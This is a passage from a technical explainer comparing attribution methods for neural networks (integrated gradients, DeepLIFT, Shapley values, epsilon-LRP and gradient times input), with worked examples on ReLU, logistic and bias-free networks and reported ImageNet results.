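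For integrated gradients, the weighted sum on the line is $3\alpha - 1$, which is negative until $\alpha = \tfrac13$. Both slopes are 0 up to that point and 1 for the remaining two thirds, so the attributions are $2 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac43$ and $1 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac23$. DeepLIFT divides the change in output, 2, by the change in the weighted sum, 3, and multiplies the result by each feature's change, which also gives $(\tfrac43, \tfrac23)$.

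To compute the Shapley values, we need the output at the two mixed inputs. With only $x_1$ switched on, the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2 - 1) = 1$. With only $x_2$ switched on, it is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 1) = 0$. If $x_1$ is switched on first, each feature adds 1. If $x_2$ is switched on first, it adds 0 and $x_1$ then adds 2. Averaging over the two orders gives $\tfrac32$ for $x_1$ and $\tfrac12$ for $x_2$.

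The gap arises because the Shapley value includes the effect of changing each feature alone, and changing $x_2$ alone leaves the unit at zero. So $x_2$ gets credit only in the order where $x_1$ changes first and brings the unit past its threshold. Integrated gradients follows a straight line on which the features grow together, and whenever the unit is active, both raise the output in proportion to their changes. It never evaluates the model at $(2, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$, so the effect of changing one feature alone does not influence its attributions.

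Replacing the 1 with other thresholds $c$ shows how the gap depends on the bias:

| Threshold $c$ | Output at $(2, 1)$ | Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | Discrete Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | $(2, 1)$ | $(2, 1)$ |
| 1 | 2 | $(\tfrac43, \tfrac23)$ | $(\tfrac32, \tfrac12)$ |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | $(1, \tfrac12)$ | $(1, \tfrac12)$ |
| 2 | 1 | $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13)$ | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ |

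Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT assign $x_1$ two thirds of the output at every threshold, because it contributes two thirds of the change in the weighted sum. The Shapley value assigns it between half and three quarters, depending on the threshold. At $c = 2$, neither feature can activate the unit without the other, so the Shapley value assigns each of them half.

The agreement at $c = 0$ occurs because the weighted sum is not negative at any of the mixed inputs, so the unit behaves as a linear model throughout. The agreement at $c = 1.5$ is a coincidence of the numbers chosen and disappears if the threshold moves slightly.

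### Logistic regression

A logistic regression is a single unit with a sigmoid. Its weighted sum is the logit, or log-odds, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. One can explain either the log-odds, which are linear in the features, or the probability, which is nonlinear in them.

Suppose a model estimates the chance of an illness from two findings, each recorded as 1 if present and 0 if absent, with log-odds of $-3 + 4x_1 + 2x_2$. For a patient with neither finding, the log-odds are $-3$ and the probability is 0.047. For a patient with both, the log-odds are 3 and the probability is 0.953, which is 0.905 higher. With the first patient as the baseline, the methods explain the second patient's result as follows:

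| Method | On the log-odds | On the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $(4, 2)$ | $(0.181, 0.090)$ |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | $(4, 2)$ | $(0.603, 0.302)$ |
| Discrete Shapley value | $(4, 2)$ | $(0.684, 0.222)$ |

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both multiply 4 and 2 by the average slope of the sigmoid between $-3$ and 3, which is $0.905/6 = 0.151$. Gradient times input uses the slope at 3, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. That slope is 0.045, so the attributions add up to only 0.271 of the total increase of 0.905. The Shapley value also depends on the probability with each finding alone, which is 0.731 for the first and 0.269 for the second. It gives the first finding 76 per cent of the increase, compared with 67 per cent under integrated gradients.

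For a single patient and baseline, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT therefore rank the features identically on both scales. When attributions are totaled over many patients, the rankings on the two scales can differ, because the average slope varies between patients. For example, with three patients and a baseline log-odds of 0, finding A might add 6 to the log-odds of one patient, and finding B might add 2 for each of the other two. A then has the larger total in log-odds (6 against 4), but B has the larger total in probability (0.76 against 0.50). *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) reports such a change in the order of features in a model's summary plots after rescaling attributions from log-odds to probability.

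Papers disagree about whether to explain the log-odds or the probability. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of models that return a decision in a single pass, argues for log-odds. In its example, a hospital triage note has two redundant warning signs. Removing one lowers the log-odds substantially, from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so an explanation of the probability can make the sign look unimportant. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) grants that log-odds are easier to interpret, but points out that equal changes in log-odds do not produce equal changes in probability, and that only an explanation of the probability reflects this. Someone who uses the probability itself, for example by multiplying it by a cost, has good reason to explain the probability. If the decision depends only on whether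 the probability clears a threshold, explaining the log-odds works just as well, because every threshold on the probability has an equivalent on the log-odds.

Classifiers with several classes usually replace the sigmoid with a softmax, which exponentiates each class's logit and divides by the sum over all classes. With two classes and linear logits, the probability of the first class is the sigmoid of the difference between the logits, so the model is still a single unit and the equality holds. With three or more classes, the probability depends on several weighted sums, and the proof does not apply. For explanations of the logits, Shrikumar and colleagues suggest taking each feature's contribution to a class and subtracting its average contribution over all classes. This removes any part of the contribution that is the same for every class, which would not affect the softmax output. With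 two classes, the result is half the feature's contribution to the log-odds.

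## ReLU networks without bias terms

On a single ReLU, gradient times input failed when the bias put a bend in the function between the baseline and the input. In a ReLU network without biases, the straight line from zero to the input never crosses a bend, however many layers the network has. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT therefore give the same attributions with a zero baseline, though the discrete Shapley value usually still differs.

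### Why the gradient is constant

A ReLU network without biases only forms weighted sums and turns negative ones into zero. If we multiply the input by a positive number $a$, every weighted sum in the first layer grows by the factor $a$. None of them changes sign, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(az) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, and the first layer's outputs grow by the same factor. Repeating the argument for each later layer gives

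$$f(ax) = a f(x) \quad \text{for every } a > 0$$

A function with this property is homogeneous of degree 1. Biases usually destroy the property. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ is 1 at $x = 2$ but 3 at $x = 4$.

Since no weighted sum changes sign between zero and $x$, each unit is either active along the whole ray or inactive along the whole ray. The network therefore acts as one linear model on that ray, though it can act as a different one on a ray in another direction. The gradient at $\alpha x$ equals the gradient at $x$ for every $\alpha$ above zero, so integrated gradients averages a constant:

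$$x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha = x_i\, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The right-hand side is gradient times input. The gradient at zero itself may not exist, but a single point does not affect the integral.

The output at the zero baseline is zero, so the attributions add up to $f(x)$. The last layer can keep its biases because they add a constant to each output, which changes neither the gradients nor the difference $f(x) - f(0)$.

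*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) computes integrated gradients exactly for ReLU networks with biases by finding every point where the path crosses a bend. The gradient is constant between consecutive crossings, so one gradient per piece is enough. Sotoudeh and Thakur used the exact values to check the usual sampling method on three networks that classify small photographs. The sampled attributions had average relative errors of 25 to 45 per cent, even with enough points to bring their sum close to the correct total. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that the individual attributions are accurate. Without biases, the path from zero has only one piece, so a single gradient gives the exact result.

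### Other degrees and Euler's theorem

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove a more general result. Suppose $f$ is homogeneous of degree $k$, so that $f(\alpha x) = \alpha^k f(x)$ for positive $\alpha$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ and dividing by $\alpha$ shows how the gradient changes along the ray:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x) = \alpha^{k-1}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

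The integral of $\alpha^{k-1}$ from 0 to 1 is $1/k$, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives

$$\frac{1}{k}\, x_i\, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Hesse and colleagues state this for $k \geq 1$, and $k = 1$ is the case of bias-free ReLU networks.

The factor $1/k$ also follows from completeness and Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. Differentiating $f(\alpha x) = \alpha^k f(x)$ with respect to $\alpha$ and then setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the theorem:

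$$\sum_i x_i\, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} = k f(x)$$

The gradient times input attributions therefore sum to $k$ times the output, and dividing them by $k$ makes them sum to the output. For $f = x_1^2 x_2$ at $(2, 1)$, the output is 4 and the degree is 3. Gradient times input gives $(8, 4)$, which sums to 12, and integrated gradients gives $(\tfrac83, \tfrac43)$, which sums to 4. Euler's theorem determines only the sum, so we need the formula for the gradient along the ray to show that integrated gradients equals gradient times input divided by $k$ for each feature.

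This also explains the earlier result for $x_1^2 + 3x_2$ at $(2, 1)$, where gradient times input gave $(8, 3)$ instead of $(4, 3)$. The first term has degree 2, so its attribution was twice what it should be, while the second has degree 1 and its attribution was correct. No single factor can correct both, because the sum is not homogeneous.

### DeepLIFT agrees, but the Shapley value does not

In a bias-free ReLU network with a zero baseline, every unit is zero in the baseline run. DeepLIFT's ratio for a ReLU is therefore

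$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - 0}{z - 0}$$

which is 1 for positive $z$ and 0 for negative $z$. These are also the ReLU's derivatives, so DeepLIFT's backward pass is the ordinary one and its attributions are gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues prove this in two steps, by way of epsilon-LRP, which gives the same attributions here.

DeepLIFT and gradient times input agree because of the shape of the ReLU as well as the zeros in the baseline run. Tanh is also zero at zero, but at $z = 2$ its ratio of output to input is 0.48 and its derivative is only 0.07. The two methods would therefore generally give different attributions for a bias-free tanh network.

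DeepLIFT is implementation invariant on bias-free ReLU networks with a zero baseline, because there it equals gradient times input, which depends only on the function the network computes. It is not implementation invariant in general.

For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at $(2, 1)$, the Shapley value differs from the attribution given by the other three methods. The weighted sum and the output are both 1, and the derivatives are 1 and $-1$, so gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all give $(2, -1)$.

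For the Shapley value, we also need the outputs with only one feature switched on, which are 2 at $(2, 0)$ and 0 at $(0, 1)$. If $x_1$ is switched on first, it adds 2 and $x_2$ then subtracts 1. If $x_2$ is switched on first, it has no effect, because the unit is already at zero, and $x_1$ then adds 1. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders gives Shapley values of $(1.5, -0.5)$.

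As with the single unit with a bias, the Shapley value can differ from the other methods because of the mixed inputs. These lie off the ray, so different units can be active there. If no unit changes sign between the mixed inputs, the Shapley value agrees with the other methods.

Moving the input closer to the baseline does not shrink the relative gap between the Shapley values and the other methods. On smooth networks, the methods all converge as the distance shrinks, but here the network is not differentiable at the baseline. Since every output scales with the input, the Shapley values do too. At $(0.002, 0.001)$ they are $(0.0015, -0.0005)$, while the other methods give $(0.002, -0.001)$, so the relative gap is the same as before.

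### Baselines other than zero

The equality also depends on the baseline. With the same function and input but a baseline of $(0, 1)$, only $x_1$ changes, and the output rises from 0 to 1. On the path from $(0, 1)$ to $(2, 1)$, the weighted sum is $2\alpha - 1$, which is negative for the first half. The average slope in $x_1$ is therefore $\tfrac12$, and integrated gradients gives $(1, 0)$. Gradient times difference uses the slope of 1 at the input and gives $(2, 0)$, twice the change in output. DeepLIFT and the Shapley value both give $(1, 0)$, because they are complete and only one feature has changed.

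A non-zero baseline has the same effect as adding biases. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the changes from the baseline $(0, 1)$, the function becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 - u_2 - 1)$, which has a bias of $-1$ and a baseline of zero. In general, a baseline $x'$ adds a bias to each first-layer unit equal to that unit's weighted sum at $x'$.

With a non-zero baseline, integrated gradients still equals the gradient times the difference between the input and the baseline if the baseline is a positive multiple of the input. The path then stays on one ray from the origin, and the gradient is constant along it.

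For images, the meaning of a zero input depends on the preprocessing. Standard preprocessing for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, subtracts an average colour from every pixel, so a zero input is a uniform grey picture and a black picture is a non-zero baseline. On a bias-free classifier with this preprocessing, gradient times input gives the integrated gradients for the grey baseline but generally not for the black one. Hesse and colleagues also warn that a zero baseline tends to give low attributions to features near zero, which can be misleading. For example, a pixel close to the average grey gets a low attribution even if its colour matters to the classifier.

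### How much of the output comes from the biases

When a network has biases, there is an exact formula for the part of the output that gradient times input leaves out. Multiplying the input and all the biases by $a$ multiplies the output of a ReLU network by $a$. The output is therefore homogeneous of degree 1 in the inputs and biases together, and Euler's theorem gives

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}$$

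where the $b_j$ are the biases. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove this identity and use both sums to explain a network. For $\max(0,\; 2x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at $(2, 1)$, the first sum is 5 and the bias contributes $-2$, which gives the correct output of 3. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* applies the identity to each class's score separately; *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports that it holds numerically with an error of about $6 \times 10^{-16}$, which is rounding error.

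Assigning part of the output to the biases can give a very different explanation from integrated gradients. For $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the identity assigns the whole output of 1 to the outer bias and nothing to $x$. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline assigns all of it to $x$.

Srinivas and Fleuret also count the running averages in batch normalisation as biases. A batch normalisation layer subtracts each unit's mean over the training data, which shifts the unit by a constant. In the networks they examined, these biases were often much larger than the explicit ones. Removing only the explicit biases from such a network can therefore leave it far from homogeneous.

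### The test on ImageNet

Hesse and colleagues tested the equality on three image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG16 and a variant of ResNet-50 without batch normalisation. They trained each network with and without biases on about 1.2 million ImageNet images in 1,000 categories. On the validation images, they approximated integrated gradients with a zero baseline and compared it with gradient times input. For each input feature, they divided the absolute difference between the two attributions by the size of the integrated gradients attribution, then averaged over features and images.

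| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without biases | Difference between the methods with biases | Difference without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct category is among the network's five highest scores.

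The differences with biases are very large. On VGG16 and ResNet-50, gradient times input did barely better than a method that gave every pixel an attribution of zero, which would score exactly 100 per cent on this measure. The measure gives great weight to pixels with tiny attributions, because it divides by them. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the remark by Taimeskhanov and Garreau that integrated gradients and DeepLIFT behave like gradient times input on deep ReLU networks. The remark is exactly true when the network has no biases and the baseline is zero, but it can be badly wrong otherwise.

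The small differences in networks without biases seem more likely to come from rounding errors, magnified by dividing by tiny attributions, than from the numerical approximation of the integral, which is the explanation Hesse and colleagues give. The gradient is the same at every point on the path except zero, so the choice of points should hardly matter.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, call the loss of accuracy from removing biases surprisingly minor. Top-5 accuracy falls by only 0.19 percentage points for VGG16, but by 1.44 points for ResNet-50, which means about a fifth more errors. Their 2024 paper, *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, reports a top-1 accuracy of 75.81 per cent for a ResNet-50 without batch normalisation and 73.51 per cent for one without biases as well.

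The equality does not guarantee that attributions are correct, since two methods can agree and both be misleading. The 2024 paper also tests correctness by deleting one image patch at a time and checking whether the patches with the highest attributions cause the largest drops in the correct category's logit. Removing the biases from this ResNet-50 improved the scores of almost all the attribution methods.

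The main practical benefit is speed, especially when attributions are part of training. Some training procedures penalise a network for relying on the wrong features, which requires new attributions at every step. In the 2021 paper, training a bias-free ResNet-50 with gradient times input took 0.0086 seconds per step. Expected Gradients, a relative of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, took 1.12 seconds with 32 baselines, about 130 times as long. That number of baselines came from a separate experiment on medical survey data, where Expected Gradients needed about 32 to match the accuracy of the bias-free method and did slightly better with more.

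Removing the biases also makes a classifier's decisions independent of contrast. When Hesse and colleagues multiplied the preprocessed images by smaller and smaller factors, the accuracy of the ordinary AlexNet dropped sharply, but the bias-free version kept its accuracy. All its logits shrink by the same factor, so their order stays the same, but the probabilities change. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, halving the contrast lowers the first class's probability from 0.88 to 0.73. The probabilities are not homogeneous, so the equality between the attribution methods holds only for the logits.

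### Which layers preserve the equality

A network is homogeneous of degree 1 if every layer is. The most common components behave as follows:

| Component | Degree 1? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums and convolutions without biases, average pooling | yes | they are linear |
| Skip connections | yes | they add quantities that scale alike |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | yes | each side of zero is a straight line through the origin |
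| Max pooling | yes | scaling does not change which value is largest |
| Batch normalisation | not in its usual form | it shifts its input by a constant |
| Sigmoid, softplus | no | they are not zero at zero |
| Tanh, GELU, Swish | no | they are zero at zero, but curved |
| Layer normalisation | no | it largely cancels any change of scale |

A network can use batch normalisation and still be homogeneous. Markou (2026), in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, describes a network for removing noise from photographs whose batch normalisation only divides by a stored variance. During training, the layer computes the variance from the current batch, so the network is homogeneous only after training, when the variance is fixed. Markou compared the output for a scaled image with the scaled output for the original. The two matched exactly when the scaling factor was a power of two,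 which computers can multiply by without rounding, and to within 0.01 per cent for other factors. A single layer normalisation raised the relative error to about 90 per cent.

Anyone can run the same check before replacing integrated gradients with gradient times input, by comparing $f(2x) - f(0)$ with $2(f(x) - f(0))$. If they differ by more than rounding error, the network is not homogeneous of degree 1, even after allowing for output biases. Passing the check at a few inputs and scaling factors is good evidence of homogeneity but not a proof.

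A large language model without biases is not necessarily homogeneous of degree 1. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, notes that many open-weight models have no biases in their linear layers. Yet for Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, multiplying the matrix of derivatives by the input did not reproduce the output. By Euler's theorem, it would have done so if the models were homogeneous of degree 1. Golden could reproduce the output almost exactly only by treating the normalisation factors, the attention weights and the nonlinear parts of the activation functions as constants when computing the derivatives. The resulting matrix is not the model's true gradient, so the proof that gradient times input equals integrated gradients does not apply to it.

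## Writing the methods as modified gradients

Epsilon-LRP gave the same attributions as gradient times input, $(4, 1)$, on $\max(0,\; 2x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at $(2, 1)$, although the definition of epsilon-LRP contains no derivative. Ancona and colleagues explain such matches by showing that gradient times input, epsilon-LRP and DeepLIFT all use the same backward pass, except for the number each method uses at a nonlinearity, where ordinary backpropagation uses the slope.

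### Derivatives as sums over paths

In a layered network, a feature affects the output along several paths, each of which runs through one unit per layer. For example, take

$$f(x) = 3A(z_1) - A(z_2), \qquad z_1 = 2x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2$$

where $A$ is the nonlinearity. The path from $x_1$ through the first unit has the weights 2 and 3 and the slope $A'(z_1)$. The path through the second unit has the weights 1 and $-1$ and the slope $A'(z_2)$. By the chain rule, the derivative multiplies the factors along each path and adds the products:

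$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = 6A'(z_1) - A'(z_2)$$

Ancona and colleagues keep the weights but replace every slope $A'(z)$ with some other function $g(z)$. This gives a modified derivative,

$$\frac{\partial^g f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{\text{paths } p} \Big( \prod_{w \in p} w \Big) \Big( \prod_{z \in p} g(z) \Big)$$

which is $6g(z_1) - g(z_2)$ in the example. The number of paths can grow exponentially with depth, but nobody has to list them. Backpropagation adds them up layer by layer, and it works equally well with $g$ in place of the slope.

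Each of the three methods multiplies a modified derivative by the feature's value or by its change from the baseline:

| Method | $g$ at each nonlinearity | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $A'(z)$ | $x_i$ |
| Epsilon-LRP, with negligible $\epsilon$ | $\dfrac{A(z)}{z}$ | $x_i$ |
| DeepLIFT | $\dfrac{A(z) - A(z')}{z - z'}$ | $x_i - x'_i$ |

Here $z'$ is the unit's weighted sum in the baseline run. Setting $z'$ and $A(z')$ to zero in DeepLIFT's formula gives the formula for epsilon-LRP. Epsilon-LRP therefore acts like DeepLIFT with an imaginary baseline run in which every unit is zero. In a network with biases, there may be no input that produces such a run.

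Integrated gradients does not fit in this table because it averages ordinary gradients, with $g(z) = A'(z)$, over many inputs between $x'$ and $x$ instead of using a single backward pass. On a single unit, the average slope equals DeepLIFT's $g$. In a deeper network, a path through the network contains several slopes, and the average of their product generally differs from the product of their averages.

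### Propositions 1 and 2

Ancona and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that epsilon-LRP equals $x_i$ times the modified derivative with $g(z) = A(z)/z$, provided $\epsilon$ is small enough to ignore. The proof works backward from the output to show that $r_k = h_k D_k$ in every layer, where $h_k$ is the value of unit $k$, $r_k$ is the relevance that LRP assigns to it, and $D_k$ is the modified derivative of the output with respect to $h_k$.

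The claim holds at the output, because LRP starts with a relevance of $f(x)$ there and the derivative of the output with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose it holds for the units $k$ of some layer. These units compute

$$z_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj} h_j, \qquad h_k = A(z_k)$$

from the units $j$ of the layer below. LRP gives unit $j$ a share of each $r_k$ in proportion to its weighted activation $w_{kj} h_j$:

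$$r_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{kj} h_j}{z_k}\, r_k = \sum_k \frac{w_{kj} h_j}{z_k}\, A(z_k)\, D_k = h_j \sum_k w_{kj}\, \frac{A(z_k)}{z_k}\, D_k$$

The second step replaces $r_k$ with $h_k D_k = A(z_k) D_k$. The last sum is the modified chain rule with $g(z_k) = A(z_k)/z_k$, so it equals $D_j$, which gives $r_j = h_j D_j$. Repeating this argument layer by layer down to the inputs proves the proposition. The ratio $A(z_k)/z_k$ appears because LRP divides by the weighted sum $z_k$ but distributes a relevance that has the unit's output $A(z_k)$ as a factor.

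By Proposition 2, DeepLIFT's attribution to input $i$ equals $x_i - x'_i$ times the modified derivative with DeepLIFT's $g$. This follows directly from the chain rule for multipliers, which uses the weight at each weighted sum and $g$ at each nonlinearity.

### How the bias enters the LRP rule

The proof of Proposition 1 requires the denominator $z_k$ to include the bias. Ancona and colleagues take this version of LRP from the paper that introduced the method, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015). The bias then receives a share $b_k / z_k$ of the unit's relevance, which never reaches the features. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) describes the same thing by treating the bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1.

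For $\max(0,\; 2x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at $(2, 1)$, the weighted activations are 4 and 1, the bias is $-2$ and the output is 3. With the bias in the denominator, the shares are $\tfrac43$, $\tfrac13$ and $-\tfrac23$, so the features receive 4 and 1 and the bias receives $-2$. Without the bias, the denominator is 5, and the features receive $\tfrac45 \times 3 = 2.4$ and $\tfrac15 \times 3 = 0.6$.

DeepLIFT with a zero baseline also gives the second pair. On a single unit, it agrees with LRP without the bias in the denominator whenever the output at the baseline is zero, because both methods then divide the same total in proportion to the weighted activations. If the bias is $+2$ instead, the output is 7 at the input and 2 at the baseline. This form of LRP divides all 7 into 5.6 and 1.4, while DeepLIFT divides only the change of 5 into 4 and 1.

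The main text of Ancona and colleagues' paper gives the rule with the bias inside the sum over inputs, which would count it once for each input. In the first example, the denominator would then be $4 + 1 - 2 - 2 = 1$, and the features would receive 12 and 3. The appendix, which contains the proof, correctly puts the bias outside the sum.

### When epsilon-LRP equals the other methods

The first part of Proposition 3 is that epsilon-LRP equals gradient times input if all the nonlinearities are ReLUs. A ReLU's ratio $A(z)/z$ equals its slope on both sides of zero, so the two methods have the same backward pass. At exactly $z = 0$, the ratio with its stabilising constant is 0, like the slope that software assigns there. Biases can change $z$, but the ratio still equals the slope at the new value, so the result holds for any biases.

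According to the second part, epsilon-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and $A(0) = 0$. In that case every unit really is zero in the baseline run, and DeepLIFT's ratio becomes $A(z)/z$. Together, the two parts cover these cases:

| Network | Epsilon-LRP equals gradient times input | Epsilon-LRP equals zero-baseline DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU without biases | yes | yes |
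| ReLU with biases | yes | not in general |
| Tanh without biases | not in general | yes |
| Tanh with biases | not in general | not in general |
| Sigmoid | not in general | not in general |

Ancona and colleagues credit two earlier papers with the first part. Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) prove it by applying the LRP rule to two consecutive layers and showing that the activation between them cancels. They state the result for all piecewise linear activations, but it holds only if each linear piece passes through the origin when extended. Leaky ReLU meets this condition. A ReLU capped at 6 does not, because at $z = 8$ its slope is 0 while its ratio of output to input is 0.75. Shrikumar and colleagues also point out that DeepLIFT and LRP give similar results if all the reference activations are zero, which anticipates the second part.

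Kindermans and colleagues prove the first part by induction, and their proof covers max pooling, a layer that returns the largest of a group of values. They also show how the equality matters in practice. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 200 ReLUs on handwritten digits and computed LRP heatmaps. The heatmaps were very crisp on clean images, which they attribute partly to the multiplication by the input, since a background pixel with a value of zero always gets zero relevance. The heatmaps became worse when they added noise to the images. A crisp heatmap can therefore reflect the shape of the digit as well as what the network has learned.

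Some later papers add the condition that the ReLU network has no biases. The appendix of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) combines both parts of Proposition 3 into the statement that gradient times input, DeepLIFT and epsilon-LRP are equivalent on ReLU networks without additive biases. This is correct for a zero baseline, but only the equality with DeepLIFT needs the no-bias condition.

Sarpong and Commey apply the condition only to epsilon-LRP and gradient times input, and add that the equality fails when biases are present. They credit the result to Ancona and colleagues, whose proposition allows biases. But the LRP formula in Sarpong and Commey's survey leaves the bias out of the denominator, and with that formula the equality does fail when biases are present, as the attributions of 2.4 and 0.6 show. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) gives the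 equality for any network with only ReLU activations, without a condition on the biases. Anyone relying on the equality should therefore check which denominator their software uses.

### Why epsilon-LRP fails on sigmoids

The values of $g$ at a small weighted sum show how the methods differ. For $z = 0.1$ and $z' = 0$ they are:

| Nonlinearity | Slope $A'(z)$ | Epsilon-LRP, $A(z)/z$ | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
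| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tanh | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Sigmoid | 0.249 | 5.250 | 0.250 |

The sigmoid equals 0.5 at zero. At $z = 0.1$, epsilon-LRP divides the whole output, 0.525, by 0.1, while DeepLIFT divides only the change from the baseline, 0.025. As $z$ shrinks toward zero, the ratio for epsilon-LRP grows without limit, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, and reaches about 500 at $z = 0.001$. At $z = -0.1$ the ratio is $-4.75$, so the relevance changes sign although the sigmoid rises everywhere.

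If $A(0) = 0$, this cannot happen. The ratio $A(z)/z$ is then the average slope of $A$ between 0 and $z$, and it approaches $A'(0)$ as $z$ approaches 0.

For example, the single unit $\sigma(x_1 - x_2)$ at $(1.1, 1)$ has a weighted sum of 0.1 and an output of 0.525. Epsilon-LRP gives attributions of about $(5.77, -5.25)$, which add up to the output, but each is about ten times as large as the output in magnitude. DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives about $(0.275, -0.250)$, which adds up to the change in output from the baseline, 0.025.

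Ancona and colleagues found the same problem in convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits. On the networks with sigmoid or softplus activations, epsilon-LRP concentrated the attributions on a few pixels, without producing a meaningful picture. Softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU that equals about 0.69 at zero. Poor accuracy does not explain the failure, since these networks classified 98.6 and 98.8 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 99.1 per cent for the ReLU network. Ancona and colleagues only speculate that large values of $A(z)/z$ caused it, but the arithmetic makes this explanation very plausible.

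### The effect of a larger epsilon

The equality between epsilon-LRP and gradient times input is exact only for $\epsilon = 0$. With a positive $\epsilon$, the factor for an active ReLU is

$$g(z) = \frac{z}{z + \epsilon}$$

instead of 1. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calls this an attenuated step, because it replaces the ReLU's sudden jump in slope from 0 to 1 with a gradual rise.

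The $\epsilon$ term can remove much of the relevance. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies the rule with $\epsilon = 0.1$ at every layer to a network for the Lorenz-63 system, three equations with chaotic behaviour. A unit with a weighted sum of 0.1 then passes back half its relevance, and a unit with a weighted sum of 1 passes back 91 per cent. These factors multiply along a path, so a path through ten units with weighted sums of 1 keeps 39 per cent. The paper describes the result as similar to gradient times input but smoother.

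Researchers disagree about whether this damping is useful. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends computing the rule for linear layers through gradient times input, which needs no stabiliser because it involves no division. It warns that $\epsilon$ is somewhat arbitrary and can add noise or dampen the explanation, especially where the denominator is small. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* treats the damping as an advantage. It uses LRP heatmaps during training to stop classifiers from relying on image backgrounds, and reports that optimising these heatmaps worked better with a positive $\epsilon$ than with gradient times input, which is noisy for deep networks.

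These positions are compatible because they concern different uses. Someone who wants attributions to account exactly for the output should keep $\epsilon$ negligible, since damping removes relevance without assigning it to anything. A training procedure can benefit from less noisy heatmaps even if their totals are wrong.

### Overriding the gradient in software

The framework also makes the methods easy to program. Deep learning libraries already compute gradients and let users replace the backward step of an operation. One therefore only needs to change the step at each nonlinearity, and the library handles the weighted sums as usual:

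```
forward pass:
    store z and A(z) at every nonlinearity
    for DeepLIFT, also store z_base and A(z_base) from the baseline

backward step at a nonlinearity, given incoming gradient G:
    gradient times input:  G * slope of A at z
    epsilon-LRP:           G * A(z) / (z + eps * sign(z))
    DeepLIFT:              G * (A(z) - A(z_base)) / (z - z_base)

attribution:
    (x - baseline) * gradient that arrives at the input
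```

For gradient times input and epsilon-LRP, the baseline in the last line is zero. Ancona and colleagues print a five-line TensorFlow version of the epsilon-LRP step that adds $\epsilon$ to $z$ without giving it the sign of $z$, which can cause trouble when $z$ is negative. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and a tanh unit at $z = -0.0011$, the denominator shrinks to $-0.0001$ and the factor becomes 11 instead of about 1. ReLU units avoid this problem almost entirely because their output is zero for negative $z$.

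Captum's *DeepLift*, a PyTorch implementation, cites both the original DeepLIFT paper and the gradient formulation of Ancona and colleagues. It supports only the Rescale rule. According to its source code, Captum processes the input and the baseline as one batch in a single forward call. Functions called hooks record what enters and leaves each nonlinearity. During the backward pass, another hook replaces the ordinary gradient with the incoming gradient times the change in the nonlinearity's output divided by the change in its input, where both changes are measured from the baseline. If the change in input is smaller than $10^{-10}$, the hook keeps the ordinary gradient.

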